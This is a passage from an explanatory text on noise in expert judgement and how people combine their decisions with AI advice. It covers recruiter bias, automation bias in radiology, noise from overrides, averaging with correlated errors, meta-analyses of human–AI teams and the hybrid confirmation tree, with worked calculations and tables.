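A stronger argument for the value of noise is that it can give algorithms data they would otherwise lack. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, considers recruiters who are biased against a type of candidate but sometimes interview one anyway, perhaps because they are in a good mood. These interviews provide evidence of how such candidates perform, which recruiters who applied the same bias consistently would never get.

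Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a conventional candidate, who has a 30% chance of passing the interview, and an unconventional one, who has a 60% chance. The company records only whether each candidate received an offer, so people who never got an interview look the same as people who failed one. An algorithm trained on these records always picks the type with more recorded successes.

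| How often the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate | Recorded success, unconventional | Recorded success, conventional | Pass rate with recruiter | Pass rate with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |

If a recruiter is perfectly consistent in their bias against unconventional candidates, an algorithm trained on their decisions copies that bias. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent and occasionally picks an unconventional candidate, the algorithm makes things worse, because it copies the bias and removes these lucky exceptions. Once the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate more than a third of the time, the algorithm learns that this type of candidate is better.

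So much noise is necessary only because the company didn't record who was interviewed. If it had, the algorithm could have compared pass rates of 60% and 30% directly, and a modest number of accidental interviews would have been enough.

Cowgill tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm trained on past decisions overrode the human screeners for a random selection of candidates. Candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners, and they were also more productive once hired. The gains came mostly from people without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience. As the theory predicts, the gains were largest among candidates whom recruiters had seldom chosen but judged inconsistently. The evidence is encouraging but comes from one employer and one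 kind of job.

If the algorithm then replaces the recruiters, the accidents stop. A system that always picks whoever looks best gathers no more evidence about the people it passes over, so an early mistake can become permanent. Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to explore is perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared model. They simulated decision-makers who repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far. Several groups that learned separately were more likely than a single group that shared all its information to produce enough evidence to identify the better option.

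However, Cowgill notes that deliberate methods of exploring use randomness far more efficiently than experts' changing moods do. For example, an employer could reserve a few interviews for the candidates about whom the algorithm is most uncertain.

### Combining views instead of drawing one

Critics of noise can accept that differences between experts contain information and still object to letting one expert, chosen by chance, decide the case. They propose that several experts judge it independently and then combine their views. The two doctors, for example, could each write down a recommendation and the reasons for it before comparing notes, and the patient would benefit from what both knew.

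Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 job candidates. Firms that made separate estimates of each candidate's quality hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of the same accuracy. Firms did best when they shared a score that averaged all the separate estimates, because each firm could then use all of the information. A shared model can therefore work well if it draws on varied sources. That may be hard to arrange, since somebody has to pay for the overlapping work and rival firms have little reason to pool what they know.

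Combining judgements is less satisfactory when experts disagree about values. If one judge would give a robber two years and another would give five, the average of three and a half may be too long for rehabilitation and too short for the seriousness of the crime. Averaging would at least give robbers in identical cases the same sentence, which would satisfy the fairness argument. But a legislature could also achieve that by deciding openly which purpose of sentencing should come first.

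A combined score should be wrong less often than a typical single model, but when it is wrong about a borrower, every lender that uses it will make the same mistake. Applying to another of those lenders would not help a borrower who was wrongly rejected, so the borrower would need a way to submit new evidence and have the decision reconsidered.

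## How experts respond to AI advice

When a shared model wrongly rejects a borrower, the borrower may ask a loan officer to reconsider. The officer has the file and the model's answer, and must decide how far to trust the model. Doctors, judges and teachers who receive AI advice face the same question and don't all answer it the same way, so their decisions can vary even when the AI always gives the same advice.

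### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

Reliance means letting advice determine one's decision. It is appropriate if a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice.

| | Expert follows the advice | Expert rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

An expert who agrees with an AI has not necessarily relied on it. A doctor who spots a fracture and then learns that the software found it too would have given the same diagnosis without the software. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people for an answer before and after the advice, and used only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed. The researchers measured how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right,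 and how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Perfect reliance would give 100% on both measures.

Deciding whether to follow AI advice is a yes-or-no judgement, so sensitivity and criterion apply to it. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and the criterion is how readily they follow advice. Suppose a doctor accepts 60% of the suggestions that contradict her, whether they are right or wrong. She rejects 40% of the right ones, which is under-reliance, and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, which is over-reliance. Telling her to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would reduce one error but increase the other. To reduce both, she needs a way to tell which suggestions are wrong.

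### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest estimate of the size of this bias comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

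| Radiologists' experience | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this drop is the loss of the help that right suggestions gave, because the study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading. It would also be unusual for a product to be right in its first ten cases and then wrong in 30% of later ones. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

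Experts can follow AI advice without deferring to it blindly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a mammogram rating after seeing an AI system's output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI. This is more worrying, because the AI may merely have reassured them.

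Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its forecasts, even though it still did better than the human alternative. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to equivalent advice from a person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews both lines of research. The results are compatible, since how people treat an algorithm's advice depends partly on what they have seen it do. Dratsch's radiologists had seen ten right answers in a row, while Dietvorst's participants had seen errors.

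One person can therefore show both tendencies within a month. A doctor who has seen the software give a long run of right answers stops checking and accepts a wrong one. Once she learns of the mistake, she distrusts the software and rejects its next few suggestions, though most are right. Pranav Rajpurkar told RSNA that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Giving the AI too little weight and counting it twice

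A person can also make both errors without changing their attitude, as a study of 227 professional radiologists shows. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had them diagnose chest X-rays with or without an AI system's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the combined opinion of five specialists.

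The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's probabilities did not on average, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards them. Seeing the probabilities improved diagnoses when the AI's prediction was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

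Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes in combining evidence. A simplified version of their model uses odds, where a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1:

new odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w

If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, the right value of w is 1, and a lower value gives the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist always uses a w of 0.5. In one case the X-ray leaves her at even odds, and the AI detects a pattern that multiplies the odds of disease by 9. She should put the probability of disease at 90%, but she says 75%.

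With a second patient, a shadow has led her to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's evidence also has a strength of 3, but it comes entirely from the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 75%. Instead, she multiplies her odds by the square root of 3 and says 84%. The same habit made her rely too little on the AI for the first patient and too much for the second.

The radiologists in the study appeared to make both mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight could not have done harm on its own, because a person who moves part of the way towards good independent evidence still gains something. The harm came from counting the same evidence twice. The classifier in the study is now old, but a newer one that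 reads the same image as the doctor creates the same problem.

### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Most studies of advice report one average effect, which depends on how often the adviser was right. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) deliberately varied the quality of the AI's predictions. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely an emergency was, the AI's notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

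Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. The most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%, on a score based on the concern ratings. The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said outweighed everything else.

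If every prediction were either very good or very misleading, losses on this scale would outweigh the gains once more than about a third of the predictions were misleading. Real predictions mostly lie between these extremes, and nearly all the participants were students. But the result explains why a hospital judging a tool needs to know what its nurses do when the tool is wrong, as well as how accurate the tool is.

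### How overriding brings noise back

Organisations often adopt a model because it is consistent, then let experts override it because it is sometimes wrong. Those overrides can undo much of the consistency. Suppose ten underwriters would all charge £1,000 for a policy, and a pricing model recommends £1,400. If they all ignore the model or all follow it, the premiums are identical. But if five follow it and five override it, half the customers pay £400 more than the others, and the noise is £200. Neither the underwriters nor the model was noisy before, so all of this noise comes from differences in who overrides.

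More generally, suppose that a proportion p of experts adopt the model's figure and the rest keep their own, and that who overrides has nothing to do with what they would have said. Then

noise² = (1 − p) × own noise² + p(1 − p) × gap²

where the gap is the distance between the model's figure and the experts' average. The first term is the scatter left among those who override. The second comes from the split between followers and overriders, and is largest when half do each. If half follow the advice, the team ends up noisier than it was without any advice whenever the gap is more than about 1.4 times the original noise.

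An experiment with brain scans shows such a split. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. The table shows how often readers correctly rated the scans with these false findings as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Without AI | With AI's false finding |
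|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Without the AI, a patient's chance of being correctly cleared hardly depended on which group her reader belonged to. When the AI gave every reader the same false finding, the chance ranged from 23% to 63% across the groups. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

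People who override AI advice differ from those who don't in more than experience. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants' attitude to AI, measured at least a week earlier, predicted their performance better than age or any other demographic characteristic, and sceptics caught more of the errors. People also respond differently to the same system. Of the 46 people von Felten and colleagues tested with one AI, 11 mostly followed it, 7 mostly kept to their own answers, and 20 did some of each with better than chance success.

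If some underwriters follow a model's advice more often than others, the kind of noise this creates depends on the advice. If the model usually recommends higher premiums than underwriters would charge, those who follow it more often will charge more overall, which is level noise. If it recommends higher premiums for restaurants and lower ones for offices, the result may be pattern noise instead.

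An expert's decisions to override AI advice are also likely to vary from day to day, because the expert's own judgement does. The neuroradiologist in Planinc's study of aneurysms had an occasion noise of about 0.87 mm. Suppose software measures the same aneurysm at exactly 5 mm every time, while the neuroradiologist's measurements follow a bell curve with an average of 5 mm. If the neuroradiologist overrides the software whenever the two differ by more than 1 mm, this will happen about one time in four.

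This rule does little for consistency. The neuroradiologist accepts the software's figure three times out of four, yet the noise falls only from 0.87 to 0.74 mm, because the overrides happen when the human measurement is furthest from its usual value. Averaging the two figures every time would reduce the noise to 0.43 mm. Direct evidence on this kind of variation is scarce, because experiments on advice usually compare different people. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same expert the same case and the same advice on two different days.

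### Overrides that lean one way

Suppose that two courts use the same risk tool, that its recommended sentences are right, and that judges in both courts override 20% of them by ten months. In the first court, half of the overrides lengthen the sentence and half shorten it, so the bias is zero and the noise squared is 20. In the second court, every override lengthens the sentence, so defendants serve two months too long on average. That bias of two months, combined with a noise squared of 16, again gives a mean squared error of 20. A report that listed only the override rate, or only the total error, would make the two courts look identical.

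When judges override risk scores, they sometimes favour some groups over others. After Kentucky introduced recommended bail conditions based on risk scores, Albright found that judges overrode the recommendations to set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave lenient sentences to young defendants with high risk scores. Whether this leniency is a bias depends on the purpose of the sentence. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, but many people also think they are less to blame. The Virginia judges used the scores less over time, so a defendant's sentence could also depend on the year.

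Some overrides contain information, so they are neither bias nor noise. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child welfare hotline where workers were less likely to follow a score when it estimated the risk incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But people don't always override the right cases. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

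### Teachers and a mark out of ten

People may also treat identical advice differently because of where they think it came from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one pupil's exercise. The exercise came with a list of which of its five answers were right, and it already had a mark of 5 out of 10. That mark was always wrong, because the pupil had either four right answers and deserved 8, or one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teacher to give their own mark.

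When the original mark was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. When the original mark was too high, the average gap was 1.93 points if teachers thought it came from a colleague and 1.81 if they thought it came from an AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

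The label therefore biased marks in one direction, lowering them when the AI was harsh but not clearly changing them when it was generous. This happened even though the teachers' willingness to let AI grade averaged only -1.03 on a scale from -5 to +5, and they rated the AI grader as less able than the human one. People can thus distrust AI in general and still defer to a particular answer from it.

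Why they deferred is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the harsh AI was competent, but this is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings teachers gave it. Teachers also gave those ratings after the marking exercise, so they may have been justifying the marks they had just given. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The evidence for some of these differences is weak, but if they are real, a pupil with a harsh AI mark would also face noise, because how much the mark was corrected would depend on which teacher checked it.

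### Admissions officers and two scores

In a real admissions office, by contrast, the AI's score made little difference. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions round. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate but were trained on data from slightly different years, and they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

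This design avoids giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse, but still measures how a higher score affects similar applicants. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger disagreements between the models did not have consistently larger effects.

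The result is less decisive than it sounds, because admission was so rare. The admission rate rose from about 4.0% to 4.4%, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, so a lucky score could have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter without the study clearly detecting it. The study does rule out deference as strong as that in the mammogram experiment.

Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight in general or sensibly discounted small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and the officers also had essays and letters to read. By contrast, *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that AI appraisals strongly swayed 977 students and professionals screening research abstracts.

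Nobody can say whether the admissions officers relied too little on the scores, because there is no correct answer about who deserved a place. If an expert gives advice a weight of w and her own view a weight of 1 − w, her decision includes a fraction w of the adviser's errors and 1 − w of her own. The choice between two equally good models is arbitrary, and by giving the score little weight the officers limited how much that choice affected applicants. But they also kept most of their own noise, so the score can't have done much to make them more consistent with one another.

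### Flat prices, accuracy and agreement

Organisations hope that AI advice will reduce both error and disagreement, and in one experiment on property prices it did. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 lay people to estimate the prices of 30 flats and then review their estimates. Machine advice reduced their average error by about $105,000 and the disagreement between them by about $122,000. Another group received no suggested prices, but reviewed their estimates by comparing pairs of flats that an algorithm had chosen. This also helped, though less.

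The fall in error is the important result because, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge, people who follow the same advice will trivially agree more, whether or not the advice is any good. Suppose the five York underwriters, whose errors were -5, -1, 1, 3 and 7, each move halfway towards a figure from a pricing model. Their noise falls from 4 to 2 whatever the figure is, so a noise audit would report the same improvement for a good figure as for a bad one. If the figure is exactly right, their bias falls to 0.5 and their mean squared error falls from 17 to 4.25. If it is 9 too high, their bias rises to 5 and their mean squared error rises to 29.

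Researchers could tell the difference for the flats because they knew the actual prices. Many organisations have no such figure and use agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality. Beck and colleagues warn that this can overstate quality when all the reviewers have seen the same AI suggestions. They cite earlier work on labelling text, in which errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's labels and more random when they worked from scratch.

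Participants also differed a good deal in how closely they followed the advice on flats. If they had all given it the same weight, the scatter in their estimates would have shrunk predictably, as with the underwriters. Unequal weights leave some of the differences between people in place and can add new ones. Even so, the total scatter fell substantially. Overriding the advice brings back some noise, but not necessarily all of it, especially when people start as far apart as amateurs guessing the price of a flat. Professional valuers would presumably start closer together, gain less from the advice and be readier to override it.

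### When the person and the AI lean the same way

The calculation with the underwriters held each person's own bias fixed and added the AI's bias to it in proportion to the weight. The two biases partly cancel only if they have opposite signs. But contact with the AI may also change a person's own bias.

Von Felten and colleagues tested this with base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Their 46 participants, who were not doctors, read lists of vague symptoms from patients in Europe and decided whether each had a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical fever. The instructions made clear that colds are extremely common and dengue very rare. Each participant used two AI systems, for 60 patients each. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the other on data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue. Both systems were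 designed to give wrong advice for half of the patients.

Before receiving any advice, participants chose dengue about 0.63 times as often as a cold. The researchers took this as a sign that people had not neglected the difference between the two. That seems generous, because Europe had recorded only six locally acquired cases of dengue, according to the instructions, and the symptoms hardly distinguished the diseases. People who took the base rates seriously would almost never have chosen dengue.

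People tended to choose dengue over a cold too often. Advice from the balanced system reduced the odds of that choice by about 21%. Advice from the skewed system, which was biased in the same direction as the people, raised them by about 58%.

People nevertheless rejected most of the skewed system's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the system's was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced system. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as aversion, in which people notice that the system is skewed and then ignore its good advice too. The study's design may explain part of the effect. The patients came from invented data in which the three diseases were equally common, so someone who remembered that dengue is rare would have rejected many dengue diagnoses that the study counted as right.

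The skewed system also changed the answers people gave before they saw its advice. Over the 60 cases, participants chose dengue more and more often in these first answers with the skewed system, and less often with the balanced one. The usual measure of reliance, which compares a person's answers before and after advice, would miss this part of the AI's influence because the first answer had already changed.

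## When a human and an AI together beat either alone

An expert who receives AI advice has to combine two opinions in her head, and she may count the same evidence twice or ignore an answer that should have changed her mind. An organisation can instead collect the two opinions separately and combine them by a fixed rule. Whether the result counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. There is augmentation if the human and the AI together do better than the human alone, and synergy if they also do better than the AI alone. If a doctor is right in 80% of cases, the software in 90% and the two together in 85%, there is augmentation but no synergy.

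### Averaging two opinions

The simplest rule for numerical judgements is to take the average. Suppose a doctor and a program measure the same aneurysm with the same amount of noise. The error of their average is half the sum of their errors, so

noise² of the average = (noise² + noise² + 2r × noise²) / 4 = noise² × (1 + r)/2

where r is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Noise² that remains | Noise that remains |
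|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Averaging any number of opinions does not remove a bias that the human and the AI share, which is why the model trained on the Leeds underwriters' premiums stayed so inaccurate.

Correlated errors also limit how much a crowd can reduce noise. Averaging n opinions whose errors have correlation r multiplies noise squared by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so a hundred people whose errors correlate at 0.5 do only about as well as two people whose errors are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters may now privately consult the same AI, so forecasts that look separate may partly repeat a single opinion.

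Seeing the AI's answer first raises r for the same reason. Suppose the doctor's errors and the program's are unrelated and equally large. If the doctor sees the program's figure and moves halfway towards it, her new error is half her own and half the program's, so r rises from 0 to about 0.71. Her answer improves because it is now an average of the two. But if the hospital then averages it with the program's figure again, the program gets three quarters of the weight, and 62.5% of the noise squared remains, compared with 50% if she had answered without seeing the figure.

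In *Who Goes First?* (2022), some participants saw an AI system's findings together with the X-ray, while others had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the findings. Those who saw the findings from the start agreed with the AI more. The AI was more accurate than the participants, but anchoring on its findings improved their diagnoses only slightly because they also followed its mistakes.

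But AI help does not always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants diagnosing cancer without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time. With AI help during the task, individuals reached 75.5% and majority votes 82.6%. Voting improved accuracy more in the assisted group because the remaining errors overlapped less. Perhaps the AI had corrected mistakes that most people made and left those that varied from person to person. The accuracy of the assisted votes was still below the 84.9% expected if errors had been independent.

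Humans and AI can also make similar errors without seeing each other's answers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by people and language models. On a benchmark of questions about future events, their errors correlated at 0.96, so averaging the forecasts would leave 98% of the noise squared. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters both say 50%, they will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens, even if they reasoned differently.

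For predictions of how 43 survey experiments would turn out, the correlation between the model's errors and people's was only 0.22. But the model's mean squared error was nearly three times that of the human forecasts, so a plain average would probably have been slightly worse than the human forecasts alone. Correcting the human forecasts statistically, without using the model, halved their mean squared error. Giving the model a small weight brought a further improvement of only about 3%. When Byun and Wilder prompted the model to reason as a contrarian, it became less accurate by itself, but its errors tended to go in the opposite direction from people's, and the further improvement rose to about 6%. A less accurate model can therefore improve a combined forecast more. Such prompts are unreliable, however, as only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task they tried made the correlation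 negative.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well humans did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 update covers 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences) from 420 papers.

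Both analyses express results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Dividing by the standard deviation puts experiments with different measures on one scale, but it treats half a standard deviation of speed as equal to half a standard deviation of accuracy.

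| Human and AI together, compared with | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | -0.23 | -0.35 |

So AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better partner alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI outscored about 70% of people without it. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

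The figure of -0.35 is less certain than the number of papers suggests. It rests on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether there was synergy. Leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the figure to -0.20. The comparison is also demanding, because it measures the pair against whichever partner scored higher in that experiment, partly by luck. The figure of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

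In both analyses, chance differences between samples explained less than 10% of the variation between results. The average is therefore a poor guide to results in any particular hospital or court. In one experiment described in the 2024 analysis, people did different tasks with equally accurate AI systems and got opposite results.

| | Identifying birds | Spotting fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
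| Human alone | 81% | 55% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 90% | 69% |

If the human's and the AI's errors were unrelated, the two disagreed about 36% of the birds, and people chose the right answer in about 86% of those disagreements. They would have been right in 61% if they had always trusted themselves. On the same assumption, people judging the hotel reviews chose the right answer in only about 60% of disagreements, when they would have been right in 69% if they had always followed the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

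The wider evidence in the 2024 analysis follows the same pattern. When the human was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = -0.54). In both analyses, people still improved most when the AI was stronger than they were, even though the combination then did worse than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

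Dividing the work seems more promising. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. On average, those three showed a small gain over the better partner alone, but it could easily be chance. In the 2026 update, studies where humans and AI divided the work had better results than those where they didn't, measured against both the human alone and the better of the two. But division of work was not randomly assigned across studies, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so the finding justifies running experiments but is too weak to use as a rule for designing workplaces.

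### A second human to break ties

For yes-or-no decisions, a vote can replace an average. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A human and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human decides.

Suppose each human is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

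- The first human and the AI are both right: 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.680
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong and the second human is right: 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.096
- The first human is wrong, the AI is right and the second human is right: 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.136

The total is 0.912, so the tree is more accurate than either the AI or the human alone. It is also more accurate than a majority vote of three humans, which would be right 89.6% of the time. The tree needs 1.29 humans per case on average, while the majority vote needs 2.32, even if the third votes only when the first two disagree.

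In reality, some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy, and humans and the AI each get 95% of them right. The other 20% are misleading, and humans get only 20% of these right, while the AI gets 45%. Overall, the humans are still right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, but the tree performs very differently.

| | Independent errors | Shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI both wrong | 3% | 9% |
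| Second human needed | 29% | 17% |
| Three-human majority right | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| Tree right | 91.2% | 83.1% |
| AI alone right | 85% | 85% |

The tree now does worse than the AI alone. The first human and the AI agree more often, but they agree on the wrong answer three times as often, and no second human sees those cases. When a second human sees a misleading case, that person is usually wrong too.

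Real errors overlap in this way. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 times both for judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting world events. Choosing better people does not solve the problem. Trios from the most accurate tenth of forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent.

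Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, applied the rule to six sets of real decisions about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. The tree beat a three-human majority in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the AI alone beat the tree in all six, so the tree produced augmentation without synergy, as in the example with shared hard cases.

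### The tree compared with AI advice

Most organisations that use AI show its answer to a person who makes the decision, so it is more practical to compare the tree with people who receive AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues made this comparison using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses by dermatologists and judgements of news headlines. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled results.

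The difference arises when the first human and the AI disagree.

| | Person with AI advice | Tie-breaker in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first human wrong: sides with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first human right: rejects the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly kept their first answer, which protected them from wrong advice but also made them reject most of the right advice. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend. Tie-breakers accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers, probably because the cases that mislead an AI often mislead humans too. The tree still came out ahead because the AI was right in 21% of all cases while the first human was wrong, and the reverse was true in only 13%. The tree gains about 8 points in the first situation and loses about 4 in the second. (The difference is not exactly 4.45 because the percentages come from a separate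 statistical estimate.)

In effect, the tree requires people to be good at judging the case instead of the advice, which is a disadvantage when they know little about the subject. Compared with advice that came with an explanation, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people without help were right 51% of the time. Their judgement was therefore little better than chance as a tie-breaker, and they would have done better by simply following the AI.

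The tree also takes more work than advice. A second human had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while people with advice decided alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements independent, and a stricter test would give both methods the same number of people. Berger and colleagues also assembled the trees afterwards from answers that people had given separately. In a hospital, tie-breakers would know that a case was disputed, which might make them more careful or lead them to guess what the AI had said.

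An organisation can reduce the cost by keeping its best experts for disputed cases. When a top performer broke ties, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the weakest first readers and by 5.6 points for the strongest. When a weak performer broke ties, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice.

People can also set the AI's criterion according to how serious each kind of error is. If it marks every case yes, one human yes settles the case, and if it marks every case no, both humans have to say yes. Settings in between allow finer trade-offs between misses and false alarms, which a simple rule for two human readers cannot.

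Combining independent answers may work better for open questions than for yes-or-no decisions. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024) combined diagnoses by doctors and language models for written case studies. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups beat groups of only humans or only AI systems across more than 2,100 such cases, particularly on questions with many possible answers.

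Agreement between a doctor and an AI is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose each is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. On a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so an answer they agree on is right only 69% of the time. If there are 20 equally tempting wrong diagnoses, they will seldom choose the same wrong one, and an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. A shared misconception would lower that figure only if it led both to the same wrong diagnosis.

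### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

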